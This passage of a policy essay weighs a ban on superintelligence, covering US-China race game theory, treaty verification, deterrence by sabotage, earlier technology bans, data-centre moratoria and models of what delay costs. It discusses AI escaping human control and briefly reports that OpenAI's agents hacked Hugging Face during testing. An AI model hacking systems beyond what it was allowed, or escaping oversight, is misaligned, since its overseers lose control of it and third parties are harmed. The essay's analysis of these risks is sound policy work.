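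Most campaigners want countries to stop together. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that even Pause AI, which it describes as the most extreme group, wants a treaty that China would sign too. The objection that a ban would let rivals get ahead is stronger against a national law such as the Sanders–Casar bill, unless other countries pass similar laws.

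### If nobody can control the winner's system

The case for racing depends on the winner being able to use what it builds. In a November essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He asked researchers to leave their "default path" but did not call for a ban. If control is impossible, the country that wins the race gains nothing from it, and an uncontrolled system built in California would threaten Beijing as much as one built in Shenzhen.

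A government that thinks the danger is imaginary, as Trump suggested at the UN, has good reason to race, while one that is certain of disaster should stop even if nobody else does. Between these extremes, a government's best choice depends on what its rival will do.

### The race as a game

Game theorists study such choices by scoring each outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., May 2026) uses this method to answer critics who say a moratorium can never be in a country's interest. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, but the team published its formula, so anyone can try other assumptions.

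In one model, two countries each choose to pause or to race, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Racing makes a country more likely to be first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and ruins both countries. The model assumes no such risk if the winner is a country that paused.

A safe win scores 1, and a disaster scores minus C, where C measures how bad the disaster would be. The table below assumes that the winner takes everything, so coming second to a safe winner scores 0. It also assumes that the countries are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Under these assumptions, racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 81.8%.

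| Country A | Country B | A's score if C = 1 | A's score if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Stops | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Stops | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 |

B's scores are the same with the roles reversed. When C is 1, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If B stops, A scores 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by stopping. If B races, A scores 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by stopping. So both race and score 0.28, though each would have scored 0.50 if both had stopped. In this game, neither country will keep a promise to stop unless it would be punished for breaking it.

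When C is 4, the two countries are in a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each will leave to chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. A now prefers to stop if B stops (0.50 against 0.20) and to race if B races (−0.18 against −0.31). Neither country would gain by breaking an agreement that the other was keeping, so the main obstacle is mistrust.

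The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when C passes about 1.6. Racing against a paused rival raises a country's chance of winning by 31.8 percentage points, a gain of 0.318 if a win is worth 1. It also brings a 12.3% chance of disaster (15% of 81.8%), in which the country loses both the win and a further C. Racing against a paused rival is therefore no longer worthwhile when 0.123 × (1 + C) exceeds 0.318. If C is above about 8.9, each country does better to pause even if its rival races.

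Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad for a country as a safe win would be good, so a government that accepted the 15% figure should stop, with or without an agreement. But this conclusion depends heavily on that figure. If the risk were 1% and racing brought the same gain in speed, disaster would have to be about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good before each country preferred to stop when the other did. In general, for countries to have that preference, a racing winner's expected loss (the chance of disaster multiplied by how much worse it is than a safe win) must exceed about 0.39.

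The model also complicates Amodei's advice to keep the lead as large as possible. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if both countries made the same choice. When C is 4, A is better off stopping even if B races, and B is then better off stopping too, so the lead makes a pause more stable. But when C is 2, evenly matched countries could sustain a pause, whereas B would race when it is this far behind because cutting corners is its best hope of winning.

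### Where the model is weak

In this model, a country that "pauses" continues its AI project cautiously. It never has an accident, and it beats a racing rival 18% of the time. When both countries pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence.

Under a permanent ban, neither country would win. The following figures assume that both would keep the present balance of power, and that a country that secretly broke the ban would be certain to build superhuman AI first. If the present balance is worth half as much as a safe win, a country gains by breaking the ban if C is below about 2.3. If the balance is worth no more than coming second, a country gains by breaking the ban if C is below 5.7. A permanent ban is therefore harder to sustain than the moratorium in the model, which ends with one country winning.

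Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications in their model. Governments in the model can't continue development with more precautions, and they choose only once, although a real race would last years. The race ends with the first winner, while in reality the loser might build its own superintelligence and run the same risk again. Adding more countries would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Presidents also have to win elections, so their interests may differ from their country's.

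The model also uses the same C for both countries, but their leaders may disagree about the danger. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk Americans were debating. If one government thinks C is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, the first will race, so the second will race too.

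Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. There is also reason to expect the opposite trend, because countries in the model are more tempted to race when they are surer that superintelligence can be built. If they are half as sure, by the model's measure of uncertainty, the threshold for C falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. The rapid progress of 2026 may have made leaders more afraid of superintelligence, but it has also given them more reason to think they could win a race to build it.

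### What inspectors would have to see

Roussel and colleagues leave out inspections, which could make an agreement hold even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose C is 1 and inspectors sometimes catch a country cheating at once, and its rival then starts racing too. The cheating country scores 0.57 if it isn't caught and 0.28 if it is. A country that keeps the agreement scores 0.50, so keeping it is the better choice if the chance of detection is above about one in four. Late detection deters cheating much less, because the cheating country keeps its head start.

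Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors would need to monitor chips, the data centres that hold them and what the chips are used for. New chips are the easiest to track. To find existing ones, governments would combine sales records with intelligence, whistleblower reports, surprise inspections and data on electricity use. The largest data centres would be hard to hide because they use hundreds of megawatts.

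Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because inspectors would have to tell the permitted use of existing models from forbidden training. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this, but governments would have to develop them. Until those mechanisms exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access, which neither the American nor the Chinese military would readily grant.

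Training has also come to look more like ordinary use. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, projected that pre-training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, would fall from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power between early 2024 and late 2026. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, would rise from about 5% to 55%. In much of post-training, a model attempts problems repeatedly while software reinforces the attempts that succeed. An inspector who sees only how busy the chips are may struggle to distinguish this from answering customers' questions.

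Small projects could go undetected. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 100 chips would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about four months. The chips would cost roughly $3 million and use less electricity than a typical supermarket. The resulting model would be much less capable than the best models of 2026, so a few such violations might do little harm at first.

The treaty's inspections would become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, with no extra chips for inspectors to detect. Inspections could probably support a halt of a few years, but a halt of several decades would depend on the treaty's limits on research, which would have to prevent discoveries that a few people can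 make with a whiteboard and a small computer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang wrote in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, proposes a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's data centres with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, missiles. The threat of these attacks would deter any state from making such a bid.

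The proposal's main advantage is that it requires no trust. In the game above, a country races alone because it expects to finish first, and it has much less reason to race if its rival will wreck the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest ways to make the threat less dangerous. Governments could explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

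Three researchers at the think tank RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the proposal appeared. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, but sabotage has to come before a project succeeds, so a government must act on its guess about how close its rival is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold similarly objected that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. They might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers.

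Sabotage may also gain less time than its planners hope. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI company can keep copies of its models in several places. If covert sabotage kept failing, the next step would be to openly attack a nuclear-armed country.

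Hendrycks and his colleagues can reply that a frightened state would attack even without a written doctrine, so it is better to agree on the warnings beforehand. That is a good argument for talking to rivals, but it doesn't show that the threats will keep the peace. Scher and colleagues' treaty would also let its members disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail, but everyone would at least know which projects were forbidden before anyone attacked one.

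### Do bans on technology ever hold?

Three earlier bans show that a technology can sometimes be stopped even after people know how to build it, though opponents of prohibition often say otherwise. However, none of those bans involved the same temptation to cheat as a ban on superhuman AI would.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already ended its programme in 1969. Giving up these weapons was fairly easy for it because germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops, and it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed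 contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

The convention has no inspectors, and talks to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Inspection would have been hard anyway, because vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment. Still, most countries have not developed biological weapons, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since. The world could survive Soviet cheating because it never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. If superintelligence would give its builder such an advantage, or would escape control, a single violation on that scale could defeat the purpose of a ban.

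**Human cloning.** Dozens of countries banned cloning babies after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though the UN's 2005 declaration against cloning isn't binding and the United States has no federal ban. Compliance has been easy because few people want a clone, and infertile couples have better options. The procedure is also dangerous, as Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A company that produced a healthy clone would get publicity but would probably face a criminal investigation, while one that produced a controllable superintelligence might gain most of the world economy.

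Gene editing, a related case, shows how little a determined scientist needs to do something that scientists almost everywhere consider unacceptable. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China. The authorities learned about it too late to prevent it, and a court later sent him to prison for three years.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals, used mainly in refrigerators and spray cans, that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country in the UN has joined, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it covers. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could sell substitutes instead. Poorer countries got extra time and money to make the change, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

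Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples from other countries, without entering any factories. Emissions soon fell again.

Few companies make advanced AI chips, as was the case with ozone-depleting chemicals. But a secret training run leaves no trace in the air over another country, and a government that wants military supremacy has no obvious substitute for superintelligence. Narrow AI could replace it for some purposes, such as finding drugs. The history suggests that a ban on superintelligence could hold if governments feared the technology and could spot violations early, but would probably fail if they thought a rival might gain from cheating.

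### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. In May 2026 they decided that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They met in Washington in September, two days after Trump's UN speech. Both governments then published matching accounts of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More than 20 other countries had called for binding safety measures that month, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

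The planned US-China incident channel may prove useful if an AI system attacks a hospital or a power grid by accident, because the government responsible could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. A government also can't warn its rival about an accident that a company has kept secret. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

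The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His tone was friendlier than it had been at the UN, but he ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

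VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks contained the military agreement. China's official news agency said only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. By contrast, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that the White House put the two leaders' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons in a statement, and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The 2026 agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but without a text, either government can deny having promised anything.

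Even in Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed to limit the use of AI but not its development. He said the race for AI supremacy would continue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

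The governments would also have to decide what it means for a human to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Bessent's wording would arguably still allow an officer to defer to the machine every time, approving each strike within seconds because the software was usually right.

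## What would prohibition cost or save in climate and material scarcity?

Apart from its effects on security, a ban on superintelligence would save some of the electricity AI uses, but it might delay cheaper energy, new medicines and much else. The effect on the climate would be fairly small either way, because most of the emissions cuts that AI could plausibly bring depend on narrow tools rather than superintelligence. A delay in new medicines would matter more, because people die waiting for them.

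### Electricity and emissions

Data centres house the computers that run AI and other online services. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected that their electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Their use rose 17% in 2025, and AI accounts for about three-quarters of the projected increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

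The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). If demand keeps growing at the rate the agency forecasts for 2027, data centres' share will rise from under 2% to about 3% in 2030.

Their emissions will grow by 70% over the same period, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, which cites the same IEA study. In 2030 natural gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, coal about half for China's AI data centres, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. American developers plan about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants, nearly as much as the EU's entire gas capacity.

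Data centres' emissions are large for a single industry but small compared with the world's total. In 2025 the IEA estimated them at around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Growth of 70% would add about 126 million tonnes, or a third of one percent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes from the world's energy use.

A ban on superintelligence would save only part of that. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, companies could keep running their existing models. Training takes up more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power, so halting it would free many chips, but the companies would probably use them to serve customers. Electricity use would fall only if they switched the chips off or stopped buying new ones.

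### Emissions that AI could avoid

AI can also cut emissions elsewhere, for example by forecasting the wind so that grid operators need less gas-fired power in reserve. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that existing applications could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, about 5% of energy-related emissions and several times what data centres would emit.

That estimate assumes that factories, drivers and building managers adopt the tools widely, and the agency saw no momentum toward this. NS Energy's *Energy and AI* summarises the finding by saying that AI "could potentially" offset data centres' emissions if adoption is widespread. A year later, adoption still lagged behind AI's own use of power, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

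The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in three sectors:

| Sector | Billion tonnes avoided per year | How AI would help |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Getting more out of wind and solar plants |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Developing substitutes that people want to eat |
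| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Better batteries and more shared travel |

More than half of the upper estimate comes from food. That part depends on whether people buy the products AI may help companies design, such as a convincing substitute for cheese.

Both estimates are also vulnerable to *rebound*, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. If AI cuts the energy needed per kilometre of driving by 20% and people respond by driving 25% further, they use as much energy as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The IEA warned that driverless cars could have this effect by drawing passengers away from buses and trains. AI itself shows how strong rebound can be, since models and chips have become much more efficient while data centres' energy consumption has kept rising.

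So far, the evidence that AI helps is weakest in the search for new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME program had predicted 380,000 stable new crystals, some of which might make better batteries or solar cells. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Hardly any of these savings require superintelligence. The IEA counted only applications that already existed and left out any breakthroughs. Programs that forecast wind or route lorries would remain legal under most proposed bans. A ban would therefore give up little of the estimated climate benefit, though it might delay inventions such as cheap fusion power, whose effects nobody can estimate.

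### The data-centre moratoria of 2026

Many Americans want to restrict data centres rather than AI models. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits for those that can use 50 megawatts or more. The moratorium will last until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The order exempts data centres used mainly for purposes such as medical care and education.

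Hochul gave rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources as her reasons for the moratorium (Reuters, 2026, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*). In June, New York's legislature had passed a broader bill that would pause projects of 20 megawatts or more and make data centres buy a growing share of their electricity from renewable sources (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

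Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislature voted to halt permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. By the autumn, at least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres by July (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

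Voters have been more decisive than legislators. Of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 13 November, voters chose to limit development in 46 (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Few of the measures ban data centres outright. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes many as targeted, with a typical cap of 25 megawatts or a pause of 180 days. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a 25-megawatt limit on 15 December.

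Sanders introduced a nationwide moratorium in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop all construction until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, made companies share their wealth with the public, and kept new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Because the bill requires all of these, climate protections alone would not end the moratorium.

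The bill would also ban companies from upgrading existing data centres. That could backfire, because replacing old chips with new ones is one of the main ways to get more computing from the same electricity.

The usual objection is that builders will go elsewhere. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, as saying that data centres "will just move to the states with more favorable regulations". The chip shortage strengthens his point. If chip makers can't meet demand, someone in another state will buy every chip that New York turns away, and total electricity use will hardly change. Whether emissions rise or fall then depends on where the chips go. The same computing would emit far less in the EU than in the United States. It would emit more in China, which relies more on coal, because coal emits about twice as much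 carbon dioxide as gas for the same electricity.

Moratoria make more sense as local planning rules, because a town can protect its own water supply even if the data centre goes to the next county. Their effect on electricity bills is less certain. The IEA found no consistent link between data centres and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026). A data centre that uses spare capacity and covers its own costs may lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. If the utility has to build new lines and charges everyone for them, bills go up. A state could make developers pay for the lines, and it could limit emissions by requiring clean power, as New York's bill would. Neither rule requires a moratorium, though a pause may give officials time to write it.

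### The promise of abundance

Supporters of superhuman AI expect it to make nearly everything less scarce. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence that shares human goals to devise cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers the possibility that AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, which would double average income every seven years instead of every 35.

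The results so far are strongest in research. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, each of which once took a laboratory months or years to work out, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AI systems proved famous theorems in 2026. Medicines are taking longer. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was too short to show whether patients live longer.

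There is much less evidence that AI makes goods cheap. It has lowered the price of translations, illustrations and computer code, but not of houses or food. It may eventually lower those prices too, but there are three reasons to doubt that this will happen quickly or for everyone.

Even the AI industry faces physical bottlenecks. Investors put $565 billion into data centres in 2025, but companies still have to wait for chips, transformers and grid connections. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, they plan far more capacity than the local grids can support, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built. Drug development has bottlenecks too. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients and two of those are spent on design, an AI that designs drugs instantly only cuts the wait to eight years. A superintelligence might shorten the other eight, for instance by predicting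 side effects well enough that trials could be smaller, but regulators would still have to trust its predictions.

**Unequal distribution.** Effective drugs for HIV arrived in 1996, but by 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them. Bostrom argues that poor and sick people have the most to gain from early superintelligence and the least to lose, but this assumes that they would receive its benefits. He notes that the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but does not examine the question in his paper. In his 2025 lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones listed the division of income between workers and owners of capital among the main things AI could change. If machines do most of the work, people who own no shares in them will depend on governments to pass the gains on.

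Some goods would stay scarce even with advanced AI. AI can't make more beachfront in Malibu, so if everyone's income doubled, buyers would bid twice as much for the same houses. Status is also limited, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things "positional goods" and argued in 1976 that people would compete harder for them as other goods became plentiful. This objection limits the promise of abundance but doesn't refute it, because clean water and antibiotics aren't positional. An antibiotic that cures a child is worth just as much to her parents when every other family has it too.

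### Which benefits need superintelligence?

Whether narrow AI is enough matters most in medicine. AlphaFold, the program that found halicin, and many of the tools used to read scans or choose among candidate molecules are all narrow, and most proposed bans would leave them legal. If enough tools of this kind can cure cancer, a ban on superintelligence would do cancer patients little harm.

Nobody knows whether narrow programs can do the work of a general system. A narrow program answers the question its makers designed it for, and people still have to decide which questions are worth asking. A general system might read the whole literature on ageing, form a theory and plan the experiments. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably ban a system that capable, while the Statement on Superintelligence might allow it.

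Narrow tools could plausibly deliver many new drugs and most of the climate savings. Rejuvenation seems more likely to need superintelligence, since decades of work by human scientists have not come close to achieving it. The 10% annual economic growth that Jones considers would also require machines that can do most kinds of work, which is close to what campaigners want to ban.

### What a year's delay costs

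About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths, delaying it by a year saves as many lives as it loses, in expectation, when the extra year of research lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.75 × f percentage points.

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, f is one half and a delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by 0.375 percentage points. A delay would be well worth it if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.8%.

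This test is easy to pass when the risk is high. At a 50% risk, a year of research would have to remove less than a hundredth of the risk. At 10% it would have to remove about a twenty-seventh, and at 1% more than a third. The test also has to be repeated each year. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level annually. The first year of waiting removes one percentage point, but each later year removes less, and after about nine years the reduction is too small to justify another year's delay. The calculation therefore supports a long moratorium only if the initial risk is high and research keeps reducing it.

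The right value of f depends on what narrow tools would do in the meantime. If they would prevent 30% of deaths anyway and superintelligence would prevent 50%, a ban on superintelligence would forgo only the difference, so f falls to 0.2 and the break-even point to 0.15 points.

Other assumptions move the answer in both directions:

| What one counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
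| Deaths, if AI prevents half | 0.375 points |
| Years of life, with ordinary lifespans | About 0.19 points |
| Years of life, if AI also ends ageing | About 0.7 points |
| Nine future people for each living person | About 0.04 points |
| Benefits 20 years late, discounted at 3% a year | About 0.21 points |

Most people who die in a given year are old. If they would have lived another 20 years on average, while the average person would lose 40 years to extinction, each death from delay counts half as much as a death from extinction, and the break-even point halves. If AI ends ageing, the break-even point rises instead, because an 80-year-old who dies during the delay loses as many centuries as a child would, and AI would prevent nearly all deaths instead of half.

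Counting nine future people for every living one makes extinction ten times as bad and lowers the break-even point to a tenth of its previous value. The delay does those future people little harm, because they still get the technology.

If AI needs 20 years to reach its full effect on mortality, a one-year delay still postpones every stage of that progress by a year. The delay therefore causes as many deaths as it would if the full effect were immediate, though most of them happen later. It does less harm only if later deaths count for less, as in the last row, or if narrow tools would catch up during those 20 years. Many philosophers reject the idea that a death matters less because it happens later, and on their view the figure stays at 0.375.

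### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people who are alive today and sets future generations aside for separate work. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because everyone would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

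(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. At that level, people would be accepting 97 chances in 100 of dying at once for three chances of living more than a thousand years. Hardly anyone would take that bet. Bostrom agrees that few people would even toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models allow for such caution. The threshold also depends heavily on rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33%.

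His more useful models calculate how long to wait before launching the AI. In these models, the risk falls each year as researchers make progress, but people keep dying until the launch. Under most assumptions, the best delay is a few years or none. There is little reason to wait long if progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low, or if it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

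These short delays depend on Bostrom's assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 0.76% of the population a year. The real rate is lower because much of the world is young, and people mostly die when they are old. His model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

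The next table compares his results, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with what his formula gives at a death rate of 0.75%:

| Starting risk and how fast it falls | Best delay at 2.5% | Best delay at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by a tenth each year | None | None |
| 5%, halving each year | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20%, falling by a tenth each year | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20%, halving each year | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
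| 50%, falling by a hundredth each year | None | 26 years |
| 50%, falling by a tenth each year | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The longer delays in the right-hand column are somewhat overestimated, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, anyone who thinks the risk is 20% or more can use Bostrom's own method to defend a moratorium of several years. At a risk of 5% or less, the case for a long moratorium remains weak unless we count future generations.

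Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point because researchers could study the actual system. He also lists ways an earlier pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, or a short pause might become a permanent ban.

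Bostrom's advice on when to pause works only if people can keep the finished system contained while they study it. In his model, nothing can go wrong before the launch. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain. If much of the danger arises during testing, the pause should come earlier than he recommends.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's account he should be more impatient than a younger man, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Another critic, on the forum LessWrong, predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison and ignore its statement that it supports no particular policy. A defender replied that the paper's view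 of ethics might still be part of a more plausible one. That defence is fair, since governments rarely give much weight to people who will live thousands of years from now.

### Jones's trade-off

Jones weighs the risk of extinction against wealth as well as longer lives. In his first model, society chooses how long to use AI. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as the growth divided by the risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American that value is about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000.

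If the annual risk is 1%, the ratio is 10 and it makes sense to start. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and society should stop at once. At 1%, when to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, Jones finds that society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57% richer with a 4% risk.

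His second model asks what one-time risk would be worth taking for AI that lasts. The answers depend on whether AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%:

| How much wellbeing each doubling of income adds | Highest acceptable risk: 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

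In the last two rows, even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1% and 2.6%, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. This is a strong argument against gambling on superintelligence to get cheap goods. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they give people more years of life, which is what extinction would take from them.

Bostrom's and Jones's models differ less than their results do. In both, the value of a longer life depends on how far the death rate falls. Using Jones's halved death rate in Bostrom's simple formula lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 50%. Discounting the future by 1% a year, as Jones does, lowers it further to 25%, close to Jones's own figures. Bostrom's threshold is higher mainly because he assumes superintelligence would nearly eliminate death from old age.

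Both simple models also compare using AI now with never using it, so they are better guides to a permanent ban than to a delay. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because a permanent ban would deny longer lives to every later generation. With a temporary delay, those generations would still get the longer lives, and giving them more weight favours waiting. Concern for future people is therefore a much stronger argument for a moratorium than for a permanent ban.

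Jones points out two limits of his model. It leaves out safety research, which might make it best to wait until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added progress in safety to the model, and after correcting an error in his code he found further cases in which a pause is best. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because if a tenth of the population died, the survivors could rebuild. People who hold this view should accept less risk than Jones's table allows.

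## Does deference or prohibition serve human flourishing?

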